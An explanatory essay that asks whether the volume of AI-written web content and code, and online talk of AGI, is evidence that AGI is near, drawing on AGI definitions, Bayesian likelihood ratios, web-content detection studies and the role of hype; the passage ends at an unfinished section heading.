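# Do the growth of AI-generated content and online talk of AGI show that general intelligence is near?

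## The question and its terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that would match capable humans across nearly all cognitive work. Several companies are trying to build one, and researchers disagree about when, or whether, anyone will succeed. Since OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, two developments have drawn ordinary readers into that debate. AI models write a growing share of new web pages and computer code, and forecasts of AGI, once of interest mainly to specialists, are now common in forums and newspapers.

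Many people infer from the amount of AI-generated content and talk of AGI that AGI must be near. In *2027*, a typical example of such talk, the blogger therandomarchivist collects remarks by Google executives, an OpenAI safety document and some recent forecasts, and predicts that AI systems will start to build better AI systems on their own in 2027. Other people infer from the same evidence that it is all hype. A commenter on *The case for AGI by 2030*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes part of this argument, saying that AI executives' forecasts deserve little weight because it is "their job to overhype".

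The two inferences start from the same facts but reach opposite conclusions. Checking either one requires clear definitions of "AGI" and "near", and a rule for deciding when a fact is relevant to a forecast.

### Language models and agents

A language model is a program that continues text. To train one, developers feed it an enormous collection of writing, a passage at a time. At each point, the model assigns a probability to every possible next word (strictly, every "token", which may be a word or a piece of one). The training software compares those probabilities with the actual next word and slightly adjusts the model's billions of numerical settings to make that word more probable. After trillions of these adjustments, the model can plausibly continue most kinds of text, including computer code. Developers then train it further on human ratings of its answers and on problems with checkable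 solutions, so that it follows instructions. When a user asks a question, the software picks a next word using the model's probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats this with the longer text until the answer is complete.

After training, the settings stay fixed. Business Standard's *Modern systems good but inconsistent* (2026) quotes Demis Hassabis, the co-founder of the AI laboratory Google DeepMind, telling an audience in New Delhi in February 2026: "We train these systems, freeze them and put them out in the world." A user's messages become part of the text that the model continues, but they don't change the settings.

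An AI agent is a language model running in a loop with tools. A program called a harness gives the model a goal and a list of tools, such as a web browser, a file editor or a command line. The model writes a command, the harness runs it and adds the result to the model's input, and the model writes the next command. Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026) similarly distinguishes agents, which carry out tasks of many steps and make decisions along the way, from ordinary chatbots, which wait for instructions. One request to an agent can therefore produce thousands of lines of code that no person typed or, in some cases, read.

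### What "AGI" names

Terms for advanced AI are loosely defined. *Concepts in advanced AI governance*, a literature review, notes that writers have added labels such as "frontier AI" to older terms such as AGI, and that these newer labels often lack clear boundaries and are used interchangeably. Forecasters who want a checkable answer have to write their own definitions, which differ considerably.

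The Forecasting Research Institute's survey *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the most precise definition. It defines AGI as a commercially available system that meets two conditions. First, the system can "outperform the 90th percentile professional human employee in every primarily non-physical occupation", in all sectors, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in the job. Second, running it costs no more than five times the equivalent human labour. A 90th percentile employee is better than nine in ten of their colleagues. The comparison is with employees' performance in 2025, so the standard does not rise as people get better at their jobs with AI's help. Even this survey is not fully consistent, because a footnote describes AGI as a system that beats "the top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks,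 which is a higher standard than the 90th percentile.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group best known for the scenario *AI 2027*, has mostly stopped using the term "AGI". Its *AI Futures Model* (2025) uses the term only to refer loosely to a broad set of ideas, and defines narrower milestones for forecasting. Two of these milestones matter most for the date of AGI.

A Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) is an AI that can take over all of a company's AI research. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) say that a company with a SAR would rather dismiss its human researchers and rely on the AI than have the world's best human researchers working without AI. Their technical definition divides research into coding and "research taste", meaning skill at setting directions, choosing experiments and learning from the results. A SAR must be able to replace the company's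 entire coding staff using 5% of the company's computing power and, with a further 1%, show as much research taste as a staff made up entirely of copies of the best researcher.

A Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) equals or beats the best human specialists in almost every kind of mental work. The AI Futures Project makes this measurable by asking whether a system placed in the present day, with the resources of a large technology company and three months to prepare, could fully automate 95% of remote jobs in the United States. It need not do them all at once, but it must be able to do any tenth of them using half of the country's AI computing power. When the group uses "AGI" in its charts, as in its August 2026 update, it means TED-AI. In *A breakdown of AI capability levels focused on AI R&D*, TED-AI had meant AIs that strictly dominate top experts. The writer later explained that the comparison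 excludes narrow experience specific to one job, and conceded that the original wording had left this unclear.

Hassabis defines AGI by the abilities of the human mind, without reference to the labour market. He told Big Technology that an AGI system must exhibit "all the cognitive capabilities humans can", "and I mean all". He includes the highest levels of creativity, so the system would have to be able to come up with an important conjecture, not only prove one. In his favourite example, as the Free Press Journal (2026) reports it, a system that knows only what physicists knew in 1911 would have to arrive at Einstein's general relativity. In the version given by Exame's *Demis Hassabis prevê IA com capacidades humanas em dois a três anos* (2026), it would have to reach Einstein's 1905 results from the knowledge of 1901. Hassabis also requires consistency. Current systems win gold medals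 at the mathematics Olympiad but make mistakes in elementary sums, and "a truly general intelligent system shouldn't have that kind of jaggedness", he said in New Delhi, according to Business Standard's *Current AI systems lack consistency, continual learning, says DeepMind CEO*.

To see how much these definitions differ, imagine a system that sells for twice the cost of the people it replaces. In every desk job, from tax law to software, it outperforms the 90th-percentile professional on 92% of the tasks. The remaining 8% require a new idea or months of learning on the job. In AI research, it writes and runs experiments superbly but chooses them no better than an average researcher.

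This system is AGI by the Forecasting Research Institute's definition. It does not meet the definition of SAR, because a company that relied on it alone would lose its best people's judgement about what to try next. It does not meet the definition of TED-AI either, because top experts still outperform it on the remaining 8% of a job's tasks, so the job is not fully automated. Hassabis would not call it AGI, because it lacks creativity and does not learn after release. If its price rose from twice the human cost to six times, it would no longer be AGI by the Institute's definition either, even though its abilities would be unchanged.

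Conversely, a system trained only for AI research might meet the SAR definition while being useless to a tax lawyer. Current systems already come close to meeting the most permissive definitions. Benjamin Larsen, who leads a council on AGI at the World Economic Forum, describes its working definition as a system that can perform tasks demanding human-like cognitive function in a range of digital settings. Asked whether today's language models already qualify, he said that to some degree they do.

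Published forecasting questions have the same problem. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, criticises the definition behind a well-known AGI question on the forecasting website Metaculus as both too strict and too lax. The definition requires robotics, which lags behind the rest of the field, but it doesn't cover long tasks or original scientific insight, so a system could meet it and still be unable to do most remote jobs. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines 2023 2026*, which charts how individual forecasters' views have moved, cautions that the same person often uses different definitions at different times. An apparent change in someone's forecast may therefore reflect a change in their definition.

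### What a timeline states

A timeline is a forecast of when a specified AI capability will exist. Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, lists some of the events people have in mind when they talk about timelines: the development of a system with certain abilities, an effect on the physical world, humans dropping out of AI research, human decisions ceasing to change the outcome, a visible AI takeover, and the death of everyone. Any two of these events could be years apart.

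Forecasters usually give the date in one of two forms. A median is the year by which the forecaster thinks the event is as likely as not to have happened. A probability by a date is the chance that the event happens before a chosen year, as when Lifland and colleagues put the chance of TED-AI before 2028 at 35 to 65%. Neither form is a prediction that the event will happen in the year named. Someone with a median of 2035 thinks there is a 50% chance that the event will not have happened by then, and may well see a substantial chance of it happening as early as 2028 or as late as 2060.

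The year in a headline is often not the forecaster's median estimate. *AI 2027* is named for the year that its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, thought the single most likely. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* explains that his median had moved to 2028 by the time of publication, and that his co-authors' medians were later still. The post suggests reading the story as a fast scenario, at about the 80th percentile for speed. An interview may give even less information about a forecast. In Mint's *Why AI’s deepest mind believes the world is about to change radically*, Hassabis says he expects AGI within two to three years but gives no probability, so readers can't tell how surprised he would be if the fourth year passed without it.

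Conditions are easier to miss, and they can move the answer by years. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel how likely it is that, before 2100, more than half of the panel's members will agree that AGI exists, and in which year that will happen if it does. The experts' median answers were 80% and 2050. Since the 2050 median applies only within the 80%, the chance by 2050 is about 0.8 × 0.5 = 40%. The chance reaches 50% somewhere between 2050 and 2065, the year by which the panel put the conditional chance at 75%. This arithmetic is rough because it combines medians of separate answers. The forecast is also for the panel's agreement that AGI exists, so if the panel took three years to agree, the forecast would come true three years after AGI arrived.

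Another common condition is that nobody deliberately slows AI progress. Lifland and colleagues assume "no substantial deliberate slowdown". The AI Futures Project admitted in August 2026 that it had earlier been unclear about this, because its supplementary material implied that the forecasts allowed for slowdowns, while some of the forecasters explicitly assumed there would be none. Its forecasts now assume that progress goes as fast as is technically feasible. Suppose a forecaster gives 50% to some milestone by 2030 on that assumption, and also sees a 30% chance that governments or companies will slow progress enough to miss the date. Her forecast for the actual world is 0.7 × 50%, or 35%. A newspaper could accurately report either figure as her forecast.

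### What makes an observation evidence

An observation is evidence for a hypothesis if it is more probable when the hypothesis is true than when it is false. The likelihood ratio measures how much more:

likelihood ratio = P(observation, if the hypothesis is true) ÷ P(observation, if the hypothesis is false)

Bayes' rule, a basic theorem of probability, then gives the size of the change in belief that the observation warrants:

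new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

Odds are the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a 25% chance is odds of 1 to 3. A ratio above 1 raises the odds, and a ratio below 1 lowers them. A ratio of exactly 1 leaves them unchanged, so even a striking observation with that ratio is not evidence on the question.

Suppose someone gives a 25% chance to TED-AI by 2035, then sees a technology company advertise its new model as a step towards AGI. (All the numbers here are invented.) Such an advertisement is very likely if TED-AI is coming by 2035, say 95%, but it is almost as likely if it is not, say 90%. The ratio of these probabilities is 0.95 ÷ 0.90, or about 1.06, which raises the 25% to 26%. Now suppose the person instead sees something that has a 30% probability if TED-AI is coming by 2035 and 3% if it is not. The ratio is 10, so the odds go from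 1 to 3 to 10 to 3, and the forecast rises to 77%. The advertisement fits the hypothesis far better than this rarer observation does, but it barely changes the forecast because it would probably appear anyway. People tend to ask how well a fact fits their view and forget to ask how likely it would be if their view were wrong.

We learn little from an observation that everyone expects, but more from its absence. If no company had advertised anything of the kind, the ratio would have been 0.05 ÷ 0.10, and the 25% would have dropped to 14%.

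Given the same background knowledge, the growth of AI-generated content has only one likelihood ratio for the hypothesis that AGI is near, so it cannot be evidence both that AGI is near and that it is far off. At least one of the two popular inferences about the date is therefore wrong, and both are wrong if the ratio is close to 1. The commenter who called the statements of AI executives "a weak data point" was in effect proposing a ratio not far from 1 for those statements. "Hype" may still be a fair word for much of the output or the advertising, but that is a separate claim that could be true whether AGI is two or fifty years away.

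These ratios are judgements, and careful people will put different numbers on the same fact. Nobody can measure them the way a doctor measures how often a test gives false alarms, because there are no past AGIs to count. Even so, evidence about the date counts to the extent that it is more or less likely if a stated kind of AGI arrives by a stated year than if it does not. This standard applies equally to the volume of machine-written text, a survey of experts, a forecaster's past record, a test score, a company's measurements of its own work and a theoretical argument.

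The ratios for several observations can be multiplied together, provided that each is calculated with the earlier observations taken as known. In October 2026 the Free Press Journal, Exame and Tom's Guide all reported that Hassabis had shortened his forecast, but all three were relaying the same profile in the *Wall Street Journal*. A reader who had seen the profile should have expected such reports whatever the true date of AGI, so for that reader each report had a ratio of about 1.

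## How much text and code machines now write, and what that measures

To put a likelihood ratio on the growth of machine-generated content, we need to know how fast it has grown. In 2026, four research teams published counts of AI-written pages on the web. Each team sampled pages from a public archive and ran the text through an AI detector, a program that estimates from a text's wording whether a model wrote it. Their headline figures range from 10% to 50%, mostly because they counted different things.

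### Four counts of the web

The highest figure comes from *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans*, which the marketing company Graphite released in May 2026. Graphite randomly sampled 55,400 English-language articles from Common Crawl, a non-profit archive that takes a snapshot of the public web about once a month. The sample was limited to articles and listicles of at least 100 words, dated between January 2020 and March 2026. Three commercial detectors scored every article. For two of them, Graphite counted an article as AI-written if the AI part outweighed the human part. The third gives one verdict per article, and Graphite counted "mixed" verdicts as AI. Averaged across the detectors, the AI-written share reached 35.9% a year after ChatGPT's launch and 48% after two years. It then levelled off, at 49.6% in the first quarter of 2025 and 49.9% in the first quarter of 2026.

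For the Pew Research Center essay *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) sampled about 490,000 English-language pages of every kind, 10,000 from each of 49 Common Crawl snapshots between January 2021 and July 2026. Their detector, Open Pangram, scores each page from 0 (human) to 1 (AI). In the July 2026 snapshot, 10% of pages scored 0.2 or more, the study's cutoff. Many of the others were too old for a chatbot to have written them. Among pages dated after ChatGPT's release, the share was 35%. However, only 10 to 15% of pages carry a date in their code, and these are not a random subset of the web, according to the methodology published with the essay.

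*The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* (Dolezal, Alam and colleagues, 2026) used a different archive, the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine, to find new pages. The researchers drew 33 monthly samples from August 2022 to May 2025, fetched the oldest saved copy of each address, and ran Pangram's commercial detector on its longest paragraph. By mid-2025 the detector labelled about 35% of newly published sites as AI-generated or AI-assisted.

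The match between the two 35% figures is partly a coincidence, though Pew treats them as broadly in line. Dolezal and colleagues' figure covers what was new in a given month of 2025, while Pew's pools every dated page from more than three and a half years, including 2023, when AI text was much rarer.

In the largest and newest count, *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) analysed 5.1 million pages in all languages from 71 Common Crawl snapshots, using a statistical model to correct for the detectors' mistakes. They estimate that in August 2026, AI had generated or edited text on about 24% of all pages and 32.8% of English pages.

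| Study | What it counted | What counts as AI | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graphite | New English articles and listicles | AI outweighs human text | About 50%, early 2025 to early 2026 |
| Dolezal and colleagues | New English pages | AI-generated or AI-assisted | About 35%, mid-2025 |
| Bestvater and colleagues | English pages, old and new | Score of at least 0.2 out of 1 | 10%, July 2026 |
| Visokay and colleagues | Pages in any language with at least 500 characters of main text | AI-generated or AI-edited, after correction | 24%, August 2026 |

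Most of the spread arises because Graphite samples only new pages, while Pew also includes old ones, such as a page from 2012. The type of page matters too, since companies commission articles and listicles to attract search traffic, and chatbots are well suited to producing them. Graphite's threshold for counting a page as AI-generated is stricter than Pew's, which should lower its share, yet it still finds a far higher one.

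The gap between Pew and Visokay and colleagues is harder to explain. Both used Common Crawl and Open Pangram, a month apart, yet Pew found AI text on 10% of English pages and Visokay and colleagues on about 33%. Part of the gap may arise because Visokay and colleagues dropped login pages, menus and other pages with little text, which removed 42% of the archive. If Pew's sample contained all such pages and the detector never flagged them, 33% would shrink to about 19%. To turn 19% into 10%, the detector would still have to miss about half of the AI-written pages at Pew's threshold. That is possible, but Pew found no sign of it when it checked against Pangram's commercial detector. The amount of AI text on the English web is therefore uncertain by a factor of two or three, though all of these studies show it rising steeply after 2022.

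### How detectors err

Detectors come in two main kinds. Binoculars, one of the detectors Visokay and colleagues used, measures how predictable a text is to a pair of language models, because a model mostly writes words that models find probable. Pangram's detectors are classifiers trained on labelled examples of human and AI writing. Short texts give both kinds the least evidence. When Dolezal and colleagues tried Binoculars on passages of one to ten words, it caught 61.6% of the AI-written ones and wrongly flagged 35% of the human ones. Above 50 words, it made almost no mistakes. Binoculars also did poorly on Visokay and colleagues' non-English test set, where it caught only about 15% of the AI writing.

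A detector's result on a single text can therefore do real damage. In October 2026, days after giving the award, the Caine Prize for African Writing put its winning story under review because a journalist reported that a commercial detector had flagged nearly all of it as AI-generated. The author denies using AI, and Visokay and colleagues note that the case remains unresolved.

Counts over thousands of pages are more reliable, because a researcher who knows how often a detector errs can correct for it. The share that a detector flags has two parts, the AI texts it catches and the human texts it flags by mistake:

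flagged share = true share × detection rate + (1 − true share) × false-alarm rate

Solving for the true share gives:

true share = (flagged share − false-alarm rate) ÷ (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

Graphite measured the three detectors' false-alarm rates on 15,700 articles that predate ChatGPT, and their detection rates on articles it generated with three recent models. On average, the false-alarm rate is about 1.7% and the detection rate about 98.9%. Correcting for these rates changes the flagged share from 49.9% to (49.9 − 1.7) ÷ (98.9 − 1.7), or 49.6%, so errors of this size barely affect the estimate.

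False positives matter much more where AI text is rare. Open Pangram flagged about 1% of pages in 2021 and 2022, and nearly all of those flags must be mistakes. In Pew's 2026 samples it flagged 0.76% of pages on .gov sites, or five out of 669, and we can't tell from that whether American officials use chatbots. Even an elaborate correction leaves some error. Visokay and colleagues' model puts the AI share for 2019 at between 0.8% and 4.9%, depending on the group of sites, when the true share was close to zero.

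The more worrying mistake for Graphite is classifying AI text as human. Its test articles came straight from a model, and Graphite says it did not test the detectors on AI drafts that a person had edited. If editing lowered the real detection rate to 80%, for example, the measured 49.9% would imply a true share of 62%. If publishers had also become better at disguising AI text between early 2025 and early 2026, the true share would have risen even though Graphite's chart stayed flat.

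Pew's word counts show that the signs of AI writing change quickly. On pages created after ChatGPT's release, words that models overuse, such as "delve" and "tapestry", appeared about 26 times per 10,000 words in both early 2024 and early 2026. Em dashes more than doubled over the same period, from 5.3 to 11.2. A researcher who counted only the overused words would have concluded that AI writing stopped spreading in early 2024.

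All four studies also rely at least partly on detectors from a single company, Pangram, so an error in its detectors could distort all four. Dolezal and colleagues received a research grant from Pangram to use its detector, though they say they applied only after choosing the detector based on their own tests. The best protection against a shared error is that Graphite also used detectors from two other companies and got similar results. Graphite's earlier study, *More Articles Are Now Created by AI Than Humans* (October 2025), relied on one detector with a 4.2% false-alarm rate, and its estimates were on average 3.3 percentage points higher.

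### The forecast of 90% by 2026

The best-known forecast about AI content is that it would make up 90% of the internet by 2026. Axios' *AI writing hasn't overwhelmed the web yet* (2025) attributed it to a report by Europol, the European Union's police agency. That report, *Facing reality?* (2022), is more cautious, stating that "as much as 90 %" of online content "may be synthetically generated by 2026". Europol credits this to "experts", but its footnote cites only Nina Schick's 2020 book on deepfakes, whose upper limit has since been repeated as if it were an official estimate.

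Read as a prediction about text, Europol's sentence was wrong by a wide margin. About a quarter of web pages contained AI text in August 2026, according to the higher of the two estimates for the whole web, and even among new English articles the share was only about half. Europol's sentence also covers images, audio and video, which none of the four studies counted, so the exact size of the error is unknown. Language models improved greatly between 2022 and 2026, but the volume of AI text still fell far short of what people had feared.

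### Machine-written code

AI companies report even higher shares for code. Google says AI writes 75% of its code. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, says Claude wrote over 80% of the code the company merged into its shared codebase in May 2026. Both figures are self-reported, and both companies sell AI coding tools.

A share of this kind doesn't measure how much work AI has taken over. Imagine a team that writes 1,000 lines of code a week. If its members keep writing 1,000 lines and an AI agent adds 4,000, the AI share is 80%, but the agent has replaced none of their work. If the team's total stays at 1,000 lines and its members write only 200, the AI share is also 80%, but the agent has replaced most of their work. To tell such cases apart, researchers have to look at what the extra code achieves.

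*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) follows one company before and after what its subtitle calls a "2x Mandate". The study counts pull requests, which are proposed code changes that colleagues normally review before merging. At the company's April 2026 level of AI use, pull requests per developer ran at about 1.8 times their earlier rate. Quality did not obviously fall. The company merged AI-written requests as often as others, although they changed about 56% more lines. The number of requests that undid an earlier change rose to 1.4 times its previous level, a smaller increase than for pull requests overall.

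Code review changed more than the code did. The share of requests reviewed by at least one person fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that got an automated AI review rose from about 19% to about 84%. When people did review AI-written requests, they left about 9% more comments, and the time from first human review to merge was about 20% longer. The drop in human review weakens the reassuring result about merges, because a merged change is good evidence of quality if a colleague has read it closely, and by 2026 nearly a third of the changes had no human reviewer.

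Demirer, Musolff and Yang studied whether extra code leads to finished software that people want. In results from 2026, they found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no matching rise in downloads. At the top of that range, each release took more than twice as much coding activity as before. Some of the extra work may have improved quality, which a count of releases would miss, but much better software would probably have been downloaded more.

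### Whether volume follows ability

The volume of AI text isn't a good gauge of how capable AI is, because the two don't always rise together. From early 2025 to early 2026, Graphite's measure of the share of articles written by AI stayed at about half, while the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), in which the research organisation Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single score for each model, kept rising.

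The earlier part of Graphite's series doesn't track model ability either. The share of AI-generated articles rose from almost nothing to 36% in the first year after ChatGPT, when the models were at their weakest. It rose only another 12 points in the second year, with better models, and then levelled off. A likely explanation is that models could already write a passable article about roof repair by 2023. Better models write better articles but give publishers little new reason to publish them.

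Price, access and incentives explain the pattern better. Graphite says that companies pay hundreds of dollars for a person to write an article, while a chatbot produces one for almost nothing. Access mattered at the start. Models that could continue a text existed before ChatGPT, but Dolezal and colleagues note that people mostly reached them through programming interfaces. A free chat window made them available to everyone. As for incentives, Graphite suspects that growth plateaued because publishers learned that AI articles do badly in search. In a separate study, which Axios reported in 2025, the company found that people had written 86% of the articles that rank in Google Search. Graphite advises clients on search traffic and is guessing at publishers' motives, but its guess would explain why growth stopped when it did.

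Visokay and colleagues' data allow a cleaner comparison, because they cover different kinds of site at a time when all of them could use the same models. In August 2026 AI text appeared on 29.5% of .com pages but only 5.8% of .gov and 6.1% of .edu pages. Adjusting for language, page length and how well connected the sites are narrows the gap between .com and .gov only from 23.6 to 18.9 percentage points. The researchers also ranked sites by how many other important sites link to them. The share of pages with AI text was 27.5% in the least connected group, which includes small businesses and personal sites, and 11.6% in the most connected, which includes Mozilla, Harvard and the American tax authority. A roofing contractor and a tax authority can buy the same model, but they differ in how much they gain from cheap text and how much they lose if it is wrong.

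The comparison with the ECI also has weaknesses. The number of AI articles can grow even while their share stays flat. If the web gained a million articles a month in one year and two million a month in the next, a constant AI share of 50% would mean that the number of new AI articles each month had doubled. But the number of human-written ones would also have had to double, which seems unlikely unless detectors misclassified many AI articles as human-written.

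A more serious problem is that the plateau appears only in new English articles. Across the whole web, Visokay and colleagues found that growth sped up from 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025 to 8.1 points a year since then. On English-only pages, it rose from 6.7 to 10.8 points a year. Pew's simpler count also shows faster growth on .com sites, from 5.5% in the first half of 2025 to 6.6% in the second half and 9.4% in 2026. If half of all new pages were AI-written and that fraction stayed the same, the AI-written share of all pages would keep rising as new pages replaced old ones, but more and more slowly as it approached 50%. Since growth sped up instead, something outside Graphite's sample must have grown, perhaps shop and company pages, AI edits to old pages, or the number of new pages.

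Growth sped up in Visokay and colleagues' series but stopped in Graphite's, so people can cite volume as evidence that AI is racing ahead or that it has stalled, depending on which series they choose. Both series cover the same months and the same generation of models, so the models' ability alone can't explain the difference.

The quality of the text is also a poor guide to how capable AI is, although people who call AI content "slop" often take it as proof that the technology is overrated. A site that wants cheap text for search engines has no reason to pay for the most capable model or to use it for anything difficult, so its output shows roughly what the publisher was willing to accept. Dolezal and colleagues found that AI-written sites are far more cheerful than human-written ones and resemble one another more (by 33% on their measure of similarity in meaning). But they found no significant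 link between the AI share in a month's sample and the rate of false claims, as measured by human fact-checkers, although three-quarters of the Americans they surveyed believed there was one.

### The likelihood ratio of the flood

We can put rough, illustrative numbers on the popular inference. Suppose someone starts with a 20% chance that AGI is near, by whichever definition and date they prefer. If it is near, a flood of AI text by 2026 is very likely, say 95%. If it isn't, the flood is still very likely, say 90%, because it needs only a cheap and fluent text generator, free access to it and a few million people with something to sell. These probabilities match those in the earlier company advertisement example, so the likelihood ratio is again about 1.06, and the chance that AGI is near rises from 20% to only about 21%.

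Even if 90% is too high, the probability of a flood of AI text in a world where AGI is not near would have to be about 24% for the flood to raise the forecast from 20% to 50%, which takes a ratio of 4. That would mean that in about three out of four such worlds, people with access to ChatGPT would not have filled the web with its output. This is hard to reconcile with 2023, when models that few people would now call close to AGI took the AI share of new articles past a third.

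The ratio is even closer to 1 for anyone who has used a chatbot. They already know that models write fluent prose on any subject in seconds, and this may well have affected their forecast. Hearing that millions of other people use the same ability adds very little.

Code deserves a somewhat higher ratio. Long programs have to run, so producing working code takes more ability than producing the same volume of web copy. Companies would also have been less likely to merge so much of it if progress had stalled in 2023. If the current amount of AI-written code were 60% likely with AGI near and 40% likely otherwise, the ratio would be 1.5, which would raise the 20% to 27%. The volume of code has grown much faster than releases and downloads, which is a reason not to set the ratio much higher.

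### Volume as a cause

The best reply to this argument is that it considers the volume of AI output only as a sign that AGI is near, and overlooks how wide use of AI helps bring AGI about. Wide use brings in money that companies spend on computing power and researchers. It also produces records of what users ask for and which answers they accept, which developers can use to train the next model.

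The reply is partly right. If heavy use makes early AGI more likely, then heavy use is also more probable in worlds where AGI comes early, and the likelihood ratio should be higher than 1.06. How much higher depends on how much money and data the use brings in, and web text is probably a small part of that. The low price that explains the volume of AI text also limits what developers earn from it. A site owner who replaces a $300 article with a chatbot's version keeps nearly all of the saving. That limit applies less to businesses that pay for coding agents all day, but it makes more sense to look at the AI companies' revenue directly than to infer it from the number of lines of code.

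Machine-written text on the web may even hold progress back. Developers train language models largely on web pages, and models that learn from other models' output over several generations can get worse, an effect called model collapse. In Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online*, Berkeley computer scientist Dan Klein asks "what's going to fuel that?" if people stop producing knowledge independently of the models. Dolezal and colleagues think enough new pages are already AI-written to make collapse a practical concern for the first stage of training, which uses web text. They expect little effect on the later stages, where developers mostly create fresh data or let the model practise on tasks. They leave open whether the damage occurs only when a model learns from its own earlier versions, or also when it learns from a web that many different models have written.

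## Talk of AGI in forums and the press

Talk about AGI could be better evidence than machine-written text, because some of the people talking know things that the public doesn't. In November 2024 Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, said only that "the rate of progress continues". By January 2025 he was confident that his company knew how to build AGI. In between, OpenAI had announced o3, a model that reasoned much better than its predecessors. *The case for AGI by 2030* suggests that o3 explains the change. If so, someone who had never heard of o3 could have learned something about AI progress from the change in Altman's tone.

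Most people who post about AGI have no private knowledge of this kind. They react to public news and to one another, so the amount and tone of the talk depend heavily on who posts, which posts readers see, and how often people repeat the same story.

### Why the amount of talk is a poor guide

The number of posts about AGI can rise because more people expect it soon, because the same people post more often, or because many people are discussing the same announcement. A count of Reddit posts or newspaper articles can't separate these causes unless it also records how many people wrote them and what they were reacting to. Counts of the word "AGI" can also rise or fall while interest in the subject stays the same, because writers also use newer labels for the same idea.

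People who expect AGI soon have more reason to join a forum about it. In a made-up example, suppose that 5% of the public expects AGI within five years, and that each of these people writes twenty times as many posts about it as anyone else. They would then write just over half of all the posts, although 95% of the public doesn't share that expectation.

Members of a forum also influence each other. In the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026), Eli Lifland, one of the group's forecasters, reviews his past estimates. In 2021, when his median for AGI was 2060, he allowed that people who work on AI safety might be selected for expecting it early. In mid-2024 he moved his estimate from 2038 to 2035. He doesn't remember exactly why, but thinks it was partly due to "spending a bunch of time around people with shorter timelines". A sceptic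 on the Effective Altruism Forum made the same point in 2025, complaining that its members keep quoting shorter timelines to each other, from ten years down to two.

Such influence isn't always a mistake, since the people around Lifland may have had good arguments. It also doesn't explain all of his changes. During 2025 he moved his forecast from 2031 to 2035, mostly because his group corrected and improved its model. But ten forecasters who talk to each other every week provide much less evidence than ten who reached the same date independently.

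Readers then see an unrepresentative part of what these people write, because websites and newspapers favour posts that get a reaction. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) opens with three quotations from "some of the most alarmed and influential voices" in AI safety. In one, Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member speaking for himself, sees a reasonable chance that within six months a disaster will kill very large numbers of people or someone will overthrow the government. The magazine calls that six-month date an outlier and reports that the consensus, even in this community, is that such extreme risks are more likely a few years away. Someone who saw only the quotations, which are the part that people share, would misjudge what most of the community thinks.

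The three quotations also stem largely from one report. On 5 November 2026 METR, a research group that tests AI systems, published an estimate that AI progress at Anthropic was very roughly twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI itself. Ajeya Cotra, one of the three people quoted, works at METR. Christiano is married to her, and his new predictions were among the most prominent reactions to the report. The third, Daniel Kokotajlo, leads the AI Futures Project, which names the report as the biggest single reason for its own new forecast. All three may be right, but their views aren't independent. Outside readers also couldn't fully check the report, because Anthropic had removed the most important evidence from the public version.

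The timing of such a burst of talk can also mislead. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, thezvi asks why forecasters needed METR before they believed what Anthropic and OpenAI had already said about their own pace. He thinks many were making changes in November that they should have made months earlier. If he is right, the sudden alarm shows when forecasters caught up with evidence that had been building for much longer.

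### Whether hype explains the dates

A more obvious problem is that some people who talk about AGI have something to sell. Belsunces Gonçalves (2025), in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, argues that AGI hype is unusually durable. In ordinary hype, a company promises a product, expectations rise, and people are disappointed if the product doesn't work. In "deep hype", the promise is to transform civilisation at some indefinite future date. Nobody can check that promise now, so attention and investment can continue for years.

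On this account, uncertainty about when AGI will arrive, what it is and what it would be for helps the people raising money. Supporters of a vaguely defined technology can change the promise when part of it fails, which makers of a narrowly defined product such as insulin can't do. The motive comes from venture capitalists, who fund companies that aren't yet profitable in the hope of enormous growth, and so need convincing stories about future markets. Belsunces Gonçalves thinks even warnings of catastrophe help, because they let investors and founders present their gambles as a duty to protect humanity's future.

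The theory explains well how loose definitions of AGI let a company claim success or keep postponing it, as suits its finances. It also gives a reason to set the likelihood ratio of executives' statements close to 1, since a company that needs investors will talk about AGI whether or not it is near.

An executive's motive to exaggerate isn't evidence that AGI is far away, because someone with that motive would make the same claim whether or not it was true. Drug companies profit from claiming that their drugs work, and some of the drugs do work. A reader who discounts an executive's forecast entirely should return to her earlier estimate and has no reason to go below it. Belsunces Gonçalves doesn't give her a reason either. The paper's abstract describes AGI as lacking technical feasibility, but the introduction says only that its feasibility is strongly controversial, which leaves open the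 question a forecaster needs to resolve.

Some of the best-known claims also don't fit the theory, because they come with dates close enough to check. By January 2025 Hassabis was saying that AGI was probably three to five years away, and Anthropic has predicted "powerful AI" by early 2027. A defender of the theory could reply that the companies will set new dates when these pass. They may, but we can test that prediction, and a company that keeps missing its own dates will find it harder to raise money on the next one.

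Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* makes Anthropic's prediction precise enough to prove true or false, then works out what progress up to 2027 would have to look like for it to come true. It puts the chance at about 6%, and gives Anthropic some credit for making a prediction at all. This is a better way to treat a claim from an interested party than just remarking that the company has something to sell, because readers who disagree with the 6% can dispute one of the steps behind it.

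Campaigners also have motives. The AI Futures Project wants companies and governments to slow AI development, and an early date for AGI makes its case more urgent. Yet during 2025 it published later dates, which weakened that case. A forecast that goes against the forecaster's interest deserves more weight than one that serves it, because the motive can't explain it. Unfortunately, newspaper reports of those later dates kept little of the original forecast.

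### How the press reported one forecast

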